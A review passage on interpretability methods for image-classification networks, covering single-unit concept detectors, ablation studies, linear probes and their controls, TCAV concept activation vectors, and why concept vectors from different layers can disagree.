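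Fong and Vedaldi then kept only the filters with the largest weights and fitted the probe again. In conv5, which has 256 filters, classification stopped improving at about 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other types of concept. Segmentation needed about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Few units in the late layers are dedicated to colours, but conv5 still represents them across half of its filters.

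Performance generally improved with depth on both tasks, with colours as the main exception. These results are more useful than a count of detectors for choosing a layer, because they measure what a combination of filters can do. As with Ozeki and Okatani's curves, though, a probe for a part can improve simply because objects with that part become easier to recognise.

Most filters also aren't specific to one concept. One conv5 filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and about 15% of the filters in conv1 were the best match for at least 20 concepts. Combining filters improved scores five- or sixfold in self-supervised networks, compared with two- to fourfold in supervised ones. Network Dissection had found few object detectors in self-supervised networks, perhaps partly because these networks represent objects with more filters.

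Even within one layer, the vector for a concept depended on the task used to fit it. In conv5, the nearest neighbours of the segmentation vector for "dog" were "cat" and "horse", with cosines of 0.81 and 0.73. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The nearest neighbours of the classification vector were "muzzle" and "paw", at 0.73 and 0.65. A classifier can use anything that tends to appear in the same picture as a dog, while a segmenter has to separate the dog from its surroundings.

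### The dispute over "object detectors"

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue that the term "object detector" is misleading. They recorded how thousands of units in the last three hidden layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet responded to the 721,536 pictures that the network classified correctly. One fc6 unit looks like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 pictures that activate it most show monarchs, well above the 75% precision required by the 2014 rule.

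But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection, and another 72 don't activate the unit at all. Of all the units they tested, the best one detected 8% of a class before its first false alarm.

A lower threshold catches more butterflies but also more of everything else. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises *informedness*:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1.

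Recall is the share of monarchs above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other pictures below it. The unit scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Yet they report that over 99% of the pictures above this threshold were not monarchs. (Their other figures imply slightly less than 99%.)

This last figure looks so bad mostly because monarchs are rare. Only one picture in 581 shows one. If the unit exceeds the threshold for 94% of monarchs and 12% of other pictures, its informedness is 0.82. At those rates, about 1,170 monarchs pass, along with some 86,000 other pictures, so nearly 99% of the pictures that pass show something else. On a test set with equal numbers of monarchs and other pictures, the same unit would be right 91% of the time.

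The defenders' evidence is no stronger by this measure. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a unit for airplanes in VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, taken from a scene-recognition project. None of the network's training labels was "airplane". On ImageNet pictures, the unit separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is an informedness of 0.71. The two sides therefore disagree more about how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" than about how selective units are, and Gale and colleagues concede that this is a matter of terminology.

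Their criticism of precision is stronger. A unit that responds to all pets and nothing else would have perfect precision for "pet" and also for "animal", since every pet is an animal. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses this example to show that precision can't rule out a concept that is too general. The paper calls this measure "recall", because it is the share of the unit's activity that the concept covers. IoU does rule out "animal", because the unit doesn't respond to most animals.

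IoU can also mislead, because the unit that best matches a concept by this measure may respond most strongly to other things. Gale and colleagues tested units that Network Dissection had named "bus" on 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which were labeled as buses. For one of the two best-matching units in VGG-16, 45 of the top 100 pictures were labeled as buses, about 150 times what chance would give. For the best-matching unit in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, none were. ImageNet gives each picture only one label, so some of the other pictures may contain a bus in the background, but that could hardly explain why none of the GoogLeNet unit's top 100 had the bus label.

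The dispute matters less if the goal is to find a concept vector. The butterfly unit is a poor detector alone, but a probe can still use its weak signal by combining it with signals from thousands of other units.

### Removing units

Defenders can also cite experiments that test whether the network uses these units. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took an AlexNet trained on scenes and switched off one conv5 unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes, some class will always show a large drop by chance, so they also tried removing random directions in the same layer. Removing a unit concentrated the damage in particular classes more than removing a random direction did.

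Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed several units at once from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The four units most important for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four reduced balanced accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. They ranked the units on training pictures and measured the loss of accuracy on different pictures, so the result isn't an artefact of how they selected the units.

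These experiments are easier to interpret than Escorcia and colleagues' ablation, which changed all the layers together and could have removed the class scores themselves. They show that the network uses particular units at a particular layer. They are weaker evidence that it uses the concepts those units are named after, because switching off a unit removes all its responses, not only its response to the named concept. Gale and colleagues accept the ablation results but think a unit that responds to a feature loosely associated with a class would produce the same pattern.

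The layer at which single units matter also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained a network with dropout, randomly silencing half of the conv5 units at each training step. Removing any one of those units afterwards did much less damage to accuracy on individual classes, while removing single units in conv4, one layer earlier, did more.

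## 2016–2019: Linear probes and the first concept vectors

Counting concept-detecting units misses anything a layer represents across many units. In 2016 Alain and Bengio avoided this problem by fitting a linear probe to each layer of several networks. In 2017 Kim and colleagues used similar probes to compute vectors for named concepts. Their method also tests whether moving along a concept's vector changes the network's output, so it gives evidence about whether the network uses the concept as well as whether the concept can be read from a layer.

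### Probes for the network's own classes

Alain and Bengio ran their main test on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. After each of its 16 blocks, they averaged each feature map to one number and fitted a probe to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The blocks form four stages, and each stage has twice as many maps as the one before it. The table shows the probes' error rates on the validation images.

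| Stage | Numbers per picture | Error after the first block | Error after the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Second | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Third | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Fourth | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

A probe on the input was wrong 99% of the time. The error then fell after every block except one, where it rose from 76% to 77%.

Most of the fall in error seems to come from what the blocks compute. The growing number of maps might explain part of it, because a probe with more numbers to combine can usually do better. But in the third stage the error drops by a third while the number of maps stays at 1,024, and the only rise in error came where that number doubled from 512 to 1,024.

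Alain and Bengio found a similar pattern in Inception v3, another deep convolutional network, and were surprised by how regular it was. These results suggest looking in the last hidden layer for a concept that is one of the network's classes, such as "zebra", but they don't show where to look for a concept that isn't a class, such as "striped".

A layer can also contribute nothing. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 fully connected layers to read handwritten digits and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network learned the task, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

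### From a probe to a TCAV score

Kim and colleagues called their vectors concept activation vectors (CAVs) and their method Testing with CAVs (TCAV). To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" at one layer, they would proceed as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Record the layer's activations for both sets and fit a linear classifier that separates them. The CAV, v, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped pictures.
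3. Take a picture x of a zebra, with activations f(x) at this layer. Let h(a) be the zebra score, before softmax, that the rest of the network computes from activations a. Calculate how fast this score changes as the activations move along the CAV:

   S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

4. Repeat step 3 for many pictures of zebras. The TCAV score is the share of them for which S(x) is positive.
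5. Repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random pictures each time. Use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

In step 3, the gradient ∇h lists how much the zebra score changes per unit of change in each activation. Suppose a layer has two activations and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one picture is (0.5, −0.1), then S = 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9.

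The last step is necessary because any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if the pictures in each set have no concept in common. In one layer of GoogLeNet, for example, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras, but the score varied too much between runs to pass the test.

The test is lenient, though. If the scores of 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of about 0.52 is enough to pass. The runs also use the same concept pictures. If all the striped pictures show fabric, the vector may represent fabric in every run, and the test will not detect this.

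Kim and colleagues checked what their vectors represent by using them to sort other pictures. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because executives wear suits. A CAV can therefore also represent things that often appear with the concept in the example pictures.

For similar concepts, they often replaced the random pictures with pictures of the alternatives as negative examples. In the same layer, a vector for "striped" fitted against dotted and meshed textures represents what distinguishes stripes from those textures, while one fitted against random pictures may partly represent "texture".

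### Does a TCAV score measure use?

The TCAV score depends on the layers after the CAV, so it is better evidence than probe accuracy that a network uses a concept. Kim and colleagues tested the score on networks for which they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. If a network still recognised cabs, it must have been using the picture.

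For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the TCAV score for the picture and the accuracy without captions both rose as the captions became less reliable.

A later experiment with captions was less encouraging. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, trained an AlexNet to distinguish dogs from cats, with the correct word written on every training picture. The caption "cat" should have counted against the class "dog". But when they computed a vector for this caption in the fifth layer, moving along it raised the score for "dog" in every picture they tested. This may be because the vector mostly represented the presence of writing, which was equally common in pictures of dogs and cats.

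TCAV scores from different layers are also hard to compare, because they use only the sign of S(x), not its size. A concept that raises the zebra score very slightly in every picture gets a TCAV score of 1. At the last hidden layer, the class score is a weighted sum u · a + b, so its gradient is u and S(x) is u · v for every picture. Each CAV therefore has a TCAV score of either 0 or 1. An average of 0.8 over many runs means only that 80% of the random sets gave a CAV with a positive u · v, whereas in an earlier layer it could mean that the stripes concept raises the zebra score in 80% of the zebra pictures.

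### What Kim and colleagues found about layers

Kim and colleagues computed CAVs in the layers of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of Inception v3. To measure readability, they tested the linear classifiers on held-out pictures. Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for more abstract concepts, such as objects and people, rose with depth. This agrees with Ozeki and Okatani's curves for single units, and it isn't open to the objection that late layers have more units to choose from.

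TCAV scores instead measure a concept's influence on the prediction of a class. The texture concept "striped" influenced the class "zebra" in relatively early layers, while a race concept influenced "ping-pong ball" more strongly near the output. The network had apparently learned the second association from a correlation in its training pictures. If these results are right, the best layer for testing a concept depends on the class as well as the concept. But the results cover only a few pairs of concepts and classes, and part of the rise towards the output could occur because scores in the final layers are all-or-nothing.

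Kim and colleagues say their probe accuracies give only "lower-bound approximates" of where the network learns a concept. They don't explain the phrase, but they probably chose it because a linear probe can miss information in a layer's activations. If a probe recognises beds with 85% accuracy, a different classifier might do better on the same activations, so 85% is a lower bound on the accuracy the layer makes possible.

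Suppose a linear probe's accuracy for "bed" first exceeds 80% in the sixth layer. By the data processing inequality, the fifth layer contains at least as much information about beds, but in a form that a linear probe can't use as well.

### Broden concepts in the four stages of ResNet-50

In *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019) compared layers using many more concepts, about 200 from Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection. They fitted linear probes for these concepts after each stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each probe used equal numbers of pictures with and without its concept, so random guessing would be right half the time.

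Average accuracy was highest in the third stage, at 0.844. The five most readable concepts there were all colours, and "sky", "building" and "head" also scored well.

By contrast, when Alain and Bengio tested the same architecture, the probes for ImageNet's own classes kept improving through the fourth and last stage. The two studies suggest that this stage makes the classes easier to separate but the average Broden concept slightly harder to read. The small network with two inputs showed that this can happen, and it seems to happen in a network of practical size too.

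The figure of 0.844 may be inflated, because Chyung and colleagues discarded all probes with an accuracy below 0.75 and don't state whether they calculated the averages before or after doing so. For example, three probes that score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 have a mean of 0.77, which rises to 0.85 if the weakest is discarded first. Discarding probes is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the third stage also had the most probes above 0.75.

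Before fitting the probes, they also shrank the activations by averaging over positions and applying principal component analysis, which replaces the activations with a smaller number of weighted sums that vary most from picture to picture. A concept that covers few pixels may have little effect on those sums, even if the original activations represent it well. Zhong and colleagues' results for faces show how much averaging over positions can change a ranking of layers.

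An average over 200 concepts can't show which stage is best for a particular concept. Chyung and colleagues leave the comparison of stages by type of concept to future work.

They then asked whether the concepts could account for the network's answers. They retrained the output layer on everyday photographs, used their probes to predict the concepts in each photograph, and fitted decision trees to predict the network's answers from those concepts. The trees worked best with the third stage. On four classes, a tree with at most five levels of questions agreed with the network 91% of the time. For instance, it used "wheel" to identify cars. But a tree could do this even if the network doesn't use wheels, as long as wheels and cars appear together.

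### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

A probe on fc7 can memorise random labels for up to 4,097 pictures because, in d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide up to d + 1 points into any two groups. The points only need to be in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). To see why, give each point hᵢ a label yᵢ of +1 or −1 and look for weights w and a constant b that satisfy

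w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i.

With d + 1 points, there are d + 1 equations and d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and b). Because the points are in general position, the equations are independent, so they have a solution for every choice of labels.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave a formula for larger sets. Of the 2ᴺ ways to label N points in general position, a flat boundary can produce

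2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the four corners of a square this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions are "exactly one input is 1", the concept from the network with two inputs, and its opposite. When N is 2(d + 1), a flat boundary can produce exactly half of all labellings.

A layer with 512 maps of 14 × 14 has 100,352 activations. If a probe is trained on that layer with 30 pictures of a concept and 30 random pictures, it has far more than the 59 dimensions needed to separate 60 points under any labelling. It will therefore classify every training picture correctly, even if the labels are random. Averaging each map to one number leaves 512 dimensions, so a perfect fit is still guaranteed. With 512 dimensions, the chance that a probe can perfectly fit random labels doesn't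 fall to 50% until there are about 1,026 pictures.

The training pictures also don't determine which side of the boundary any new picture falls on. Adding one picture makes 61 points, which a flat boundary can again divide in any way, so some boundaries that fit the first 60 perfectly will put the new picture on the "striped" side and others will not. Cover derived this for random labels and did not account for two things that help in practice: pictures of the same kind tend to cluster, and fitting methods tend to place the boundary midway between the groups.

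The same freedom affects the concept vector, because at least 100,292 independent directions are perpendicular to all 60 lists of activations. Adding any of them to w doesn't change the classifier's outputs on the training pictures, but it can point w in almost any direction. Analysts usually remove this freedom by penalising large weights, which makes w a weighted sum of the 60 lists. The direction of a CAV then depends heavily on which 60 pictures they chose.

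### Four controls

The first control is to test the probe on held-out pictures, as Kim and colleagues did. Their test sets were a third the size of their training sets, so a probe trained on 60 pictures would be tested on 20. With 20 test pictures, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so a difference of five points between two layers could easily be chance.

A probe can succeed on held-out pictures by a shortcut, such as recognising the animal instead of its stripes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a second control for a similar problem in language models. They fitted probes to predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a network trained on text. They then gave each word a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, and fitted a second probe to those tags. The second probe can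 succeed on new sentences only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They called the difference between the two probes' accuracies *selectivity*.

| Source of the activations | Linear probe: real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Non-linear probe: real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
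| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but clearly less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which helps a probe guess the part of speech without reading it from the activations.

For pictures, the equivalent is to toss a coin for each animal and give every picture of that animal the resulting label. If a probe fitted to these labels does well on new pictures of the same animals, it can recognise the animals, so a good score for "furry" on those pictures is weak evidence that the layer represents furriness. Tossing a coin for each picture would not work as a control, because no probe could then predict the labels of held-out pictures better than chance.

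*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises the random-tag control. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it the same random tag every time, which makes the control a much simpler kind of task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or complicated rules makes the message longer, even if it ends up equally accurate. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that it is unclear how to build random-tag controls for properties of whole sentences, and the same difficulty arises for properties of whole pictures that belong to no natural category.

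Random-label controls are still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a variant that would suit image attributes well. Its probes predict whether a state from a language model's chain of reasoning leads to success. Because success is more common at some positions in the chain than at others, the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' area under the ROC curve was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. With pictures, one could shuffle the label "wearing glasses" among photographs of the same person. Any advantage of the real probe would have to come from something other than the person's identity.

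A third control is to fit the same probe to an untrained network. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers of an untrained network. Random filters followed by ReLU were enough to produce this drop, and the first ReLU made the largest difference. High accuracy in an early layer may therefore come more from the architecture than from training.

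Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, applied this control to colours and textures. They compared three versions of Inception v3: one untrained, one trained to name 47 kinds of texture, and one trained on the same pictures with random labels. For each picture they calculated quantities such as the share of cyan pixels, then fitted linear regressions to predict these from an early layer. The table shows the mean squared error on 376 held-out pictures.

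| Network | Cyan | Orange | Energy (a texture measure) | Correlation (a texture measure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 200,000 | 700,000 | 2,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Trained on random labels | 0.032 | 0.29 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| Trained on correct labels | 0.070 | 0.21 | 0.030 | 0.08 |

Graziani and colleagues conclude that training makes simple concepts readable. But their regressions on the untrained network must have broken down, because an error of 200,000 for a share of pixels is far worse than always predicting the average. Those regressions can't be used to measure how much information about colour the network contained. The comparison between the two trained networks is more useful. Cyan and energy were at least as readable in the network trained on meaningless labels as in the other, so a network can learn to represent simple properties in its early layers without needing them for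 a sensible task.

In a separate network with six hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits, Graziani and colleagues predicted simple properties of shape, such as the area a digit covers. Every property was most readable in the first hidden layer. Randomizing more of the training labels didn't affect readability in that layer, but reduced it increasingly in deeper layers. The first layer's advantage for area isn't surprising, since area is close to a plain sum of the pixels.

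The fourth control is to give the probes the same number of activations in every layer. No method does this fairly, as Alain and Bengio found when they used random subsets. Limiting the number of labelled examples can also help. Hewitt and Liang describe an earlier study in which trained and untrained language networks scored about the same when the probe's training set was large, but the trained ones scored higher when it was small. Concept vectors are often built from a few dozen pictures, so layers that look equal with thousands of examples may differ in practice.

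None of these controls shows that a network uses a concept. Belinkov describes language models trained on data in which a property was useless for the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it. In another experiment, researchers removed a property from a model's activations by repeatedly fitting linear probes and deleting the directions those probes used. Removing some properties that were easy to read hardly reduced the model's performance.

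### Linear or non-linear probes

The layers after an intermediate layer are not linear, so a network could use a concept that no linear probe can detect. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili therefore replaced the probe with a copy of those later layers. They kept the network fixed up to the intermediate layer and trained the copy, starting from the original weights, to detect the concept instead of the class.

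They tried both kinds of probe on the third layer of the AlexNet trained on captioned dogs and cats. They measured how well each probe's predictions for the caption "cat" reproduced two relationships built into the training pictures, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship. They didn't report the probes' accuracies. The copied layers scored 0.78 for "no picture classified as a dog has this caption" and 0.89 for "every picture without this caption is classified as a dog". The linear probe scored about the same for these relationships as for their opposites, so it had missed the concept. The captions varied in size and angle, which probably made the word hard to recognise from the simple shapes that an early layer detects.

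Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili argue that if the copied layers can't detect a concept, the original ones can't be using it. This is reasonable as long as the copy is trained on enough examples and the training succeeds. They recommend starting at the last layer and working back until the concept becomes detectable.

The reverse inference is much weaker. After the third layer, the copy still contains most of AlexNet's weights, so it could learn to read captions almost from scratch. Hewitt and Liang measured a similar problem on the first layer of ELMo, where their non-linear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one but 21.6 points better at memorising random tags. Alain and Bengio also object that fitting a non-linear probe is no longer a convex problem, so two attempts can produce different probes.

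Linear probes miss some information. In a harder task, predicting which word in a sentence another word depends on, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe was right 89.0% of the time, while a non-linear probe was right 92.3% of the time. According to Belinkov, a few studies found that non-linear probes scored higher but produced the same ranking of the representations.

A linear probe's failures help show which layer to use for a concept vector. A non-linear probe has no single direction for the concept, because the change in activations that most increases its output differs from picture to picture. If only a non-linear probe can find the caption in the third layer, that layer contains the information, but a CAV computed from it will represent the caption badly, so a later layer is a better place to try.

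## 2020–2026: Why concept vectors from different layers disagree

Concept vectors from different layers of a network can give different explanations of its output, even when a linear probe finds the concept at each of those layers. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, showed this on Elements, a dataset of synthetic pictures that each contain four coloured and textured shapes. They trained a small network with six convolutional layers to recognise combinations such as "solid red squares". Probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer analysed, yet the TCAV scores suggested that crosses counted in favour of "solid red squares" in the fourth layer and against it in the fifth.

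The researchers designed the classes, so we know roughly what effect a cross should have. It takes a place that a solid red square could have filled, so it should make the class slightly less likely or have no effect. The score from the fourth layer is therefore the misleading one. For most networks, we don't know the right answer in advance, so we can't check the scores this way.

They found similar conflicts in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where probes for "striped" were more than 96% accurate at all the layers tested. In the second block of the last stage, stripes seemed to raise the network's scores for both "tiger" and "leopard". In earlier layers, neither class seemed sensitive to stripes. The later layer's result makes sense for tigers, but leopards have spots, so the concept vector from that layer may partly represent patterned fur in general.

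To see how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues calculated q, the share of layers in which a concept's TCAV score was higher than the average for random vectors, which is usually about 0.5. They measured agreement between layers as |2q − 1|, which is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of that average and 0 if they split evenly. Across combinations of 16 concepts and six classes, tested in eight blocks of the ResNet-50, agreement averaged 0.868. It would average about 0.27 if each block fell on either side at random, so the layers mostly agree. But 14% of the combinations scored 0.5 or less, so at least two of the eight blocks contradicted the others. On Elements, 23% of combinations scored 0.5 or less.

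### Why no later vector matches an earlier one

Let f be the function that computes a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector v₁ in the earlier layer and a vector v₂ in the later one *consistent* if, for the activations a of every picture,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂.

Moving along v₁ then has exactly the same effect on the rest of the network as moving along v₂. A single ReLU is enough to make this impossible. Suppose v₁ adds 1 to an activation just before ReLU:

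| Activation before ReLU | Output | Output after adding 1 | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later vector v₂ would have to add 1, 0.5 and 0 at once.

A more general argument applies to any differentiable function f. Consistency requires f(a + v₁) − f(a) to equal v₂ for every a. Because this difference is constant, its derivative is zero, so f′(a + v₁) = f′(a). This means the slope of f repeats with every step of v₁. Nicolson and colleagues show that f must then be the sum of a linear function and one that repeats with period v₁. They think a trained network is unlikely to have this form in exactly the direction of a CAV.

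This can change a TCAV score even if both vectors are accurate. Suppose stripes add (1, 1) to two activations before ReLU, and the class score is 2r₁ − r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the outputs of ReLU. Without stripes, picture A has the activations (1, −1) and picture B has (−1, 1). Adding stripes to picture A changes the outputs from (1, 0) to (2, 0), which raises the class score by 2. Adding them to picture B changes the outputs from (0, 1) to (0, 2), which lowers the class score by 1. The vector before ReLU, (1, 1), therefore has a TCAV score of 0.5 on these two pictures. After ReLU, the average effect of stripes is (0.5, 0.5). Moving along this vector raises the class score in both pictures, so its TCAV score is 1, even though adding stripes to picture B lowers the class score.

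Nicolson and colleagues also measured the mismatch in trained networks. They moved the activations of one layer a short distance along its CAV, did the same in a later layer, and calculated the distance between the two results. For "striped" in the ResNet-50, ordinary CAVs matched better than random vectors, so the layers' vectors have something in common. They also searched for the later-layer vector that minimised the mismatch, but some mismatch remained, so no single vector could reproduce the earlier one's effect.

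TCAV uses only the sign of the effect, so a network can fail the strict standard of exact consistency with little practical consequence. How often scores switch between indicating a positive and a negative effect is a better guide to the size of the problem.

### What else a vector represents

Two layers' vectors for the same concept can also disagree because they represent different things. Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures that strongly activate the vector for "car" in successive layers of the ResNet-50. The pictures for earlier layers contained box-like shapes but nothing recognisable as a car, while those for later layers contained whole sections of cars. The researchers suggest that the vectors represent different components of the concept, though this evidence depends on judging pictures by eye.

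A vector can also include a related concept, an effect they call *entanglement*. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the vectors became slightly similar. When every triangle was red and no other shape was, the two vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

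In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for "striped triangles". Nicolson and colleagues call this misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures containing striped triangles and so probably didn't rely on red. That reasoning is weak if the test pictures followed the same rule, because red would always indicate a triangle and a network that used it would also make no mistakes. Showing the network red squares would be a better test.

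Layers also differ in whether their concept vectors depend on position. A CAV in a convolutional layer has a separate weight for each filter at each position in the picture. Nicolson and colleagues measured the length of the vector's part at each position, which they call its spatial norm. When the concept pictures had stripes only on the left, most of the vector's weight was on the left. In a network with the class "striped triangles on the left", this vector had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from that of random vectors. After average pooling, a vector no longer has separate weights for left and right.

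Losing information about position can also make a concept harder to detect. Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs. Probes for dark corners and dark borders, which are artefacts of how the photographs were taken, were less accurate in later layers. In contrast, probe accuracy on Elements and ImageNet tended to rise with depth, although colours in Elements were easy to detect at every layer.

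Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, and plotting the spatial norms. Using several layers can reveal a conflict without resolving it. When two layers of the melanoma network disagreed about whether a ruler in the photograph favoured a diagnosis of melanoma, the probes' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, and they drew no conclusion.

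### A constant gradient at the last hidden layer

One of the two layers in the ruler example was the network's last block, where TCAV can't work as intended because only linear steps follow it. At the last hidden layer, the rate S at which a class score changes along a CAV v is u · v, where u contains the weights for that class. This rate is the same for every picture, so each CAV's TCAV score is either 0 or 1. Replacing the zebra pictures with pictures of cucumbers would not change the TCAV score for "zebra".

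The gradient of a class score is also the same for every picture one step earlier in a ResNet-50, at the output of its last block. This block produces maps of 7 × 7 activations, and the network averages each map before computing the class scores. Averaging is linear, so the gradient for a filter with class weight u₁ is u₁/49 at every position in every picture. Nicolson and colleagues therefore left the last block out of their ImageNet and Elements experiments.

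In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) proved the result for any layer followed only by a linear map and a constant. They also trained an Inception v3 to distinguish blond hair from other hair in CelebA photographs, then computed 30 vectors for "necktie" in its last convolutional block. The TCAV scores for "not blond" had a mean of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507, which is what 16 scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 would give. The mean shows only that the sign of u · v was nearly random across the 30 vectors, not that neckties mattered in about half the pictures.

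The size of u · v is still informative, because it measures how strongly the vector affects the class score. Using the class probability instead of the score also makes the result depend on the picture. If pⱼ is the probability of class j and uⱼ its weights, the probability of class k changes at the rate

pₖ (uₖ · v − Σⱼ pⱼ uⱼ · v).

The sign now depends on which other classes have high predicted probabilities. But with only two classes, the expression for class 1 reduces to p₁p₂ (u₁ − u₂) · v, and its sign is again the same for every picture.

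This does not affect how well a probe can detect a concept from the last hidden layer. S is the same for every picture, no matter how well v represents stripes. The last hidden layer can therefore be a poor place to compute a TCAV score even when it is the best place to detect the concept.

### Training the layers to agree

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, tried to remove the conflict by combining the vectors from all layers into one "global" CAV. They did this in three stages:

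1. For each layer, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstructs it. This gave the vectors from all layers the same length.
2. They trained another network to bring the compressed vectors for the same concept closer together, while keeping them apart from vectors computed from two sets of random pictures.
3. They trained a third network to fuse the aligned vectors into one. The autoencoders then translated the fused vector back into a vector for each layer, which they used to compute TCAV scores.

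In the last stage, the training minimised a weighted sum of the variance of the TCAV scores across layers and the difference between the new vectors and the ones they replaced.

They tested the method on three networks trained on ImageNet, with 50 pictures for each concept. These are the results for the class "zebra":

| Network | Concept | Separate vectors: mean score | Standard deviation across layers | Fused vector: mean score | Standard deviation across layers |
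|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Striped | 0.783 | 0.185 | 0.699 | 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet | Zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.232 | 0.503 | 0.027 |
| GoogLeNet | Dotted | 0.463 | 0.218 | 0.373 | 0.019 |
| ResNet50V2 | Striped | 0.593 | 0.073 | 0.597 | 0.050 |
| ResNet50V2 | Zigzagged | 0.578 | 0.051 | 0.597 | 0.049 |
| ResNet50V2 | Dotted | 0.470 | 0.063 | 0.479 | 0.046 |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.601 | 0.145 | 0.600 | 0.017 |
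| MobileNetV2 | Zigzagged | 0.618 | 0.095 | 0.628 | 0.031 |
| MobileNetV2 | Dotted | 0.484 | 0.130 | 0.408 | 0.021 |

The scores vary much less across layers in GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2, but the training directly rewarded this consistency, so it doesn't show that the new scores are more accurate. In two of the three networks, the fused vector for "zigzagged" matters at least as much to "zebra" as the one for "striped".

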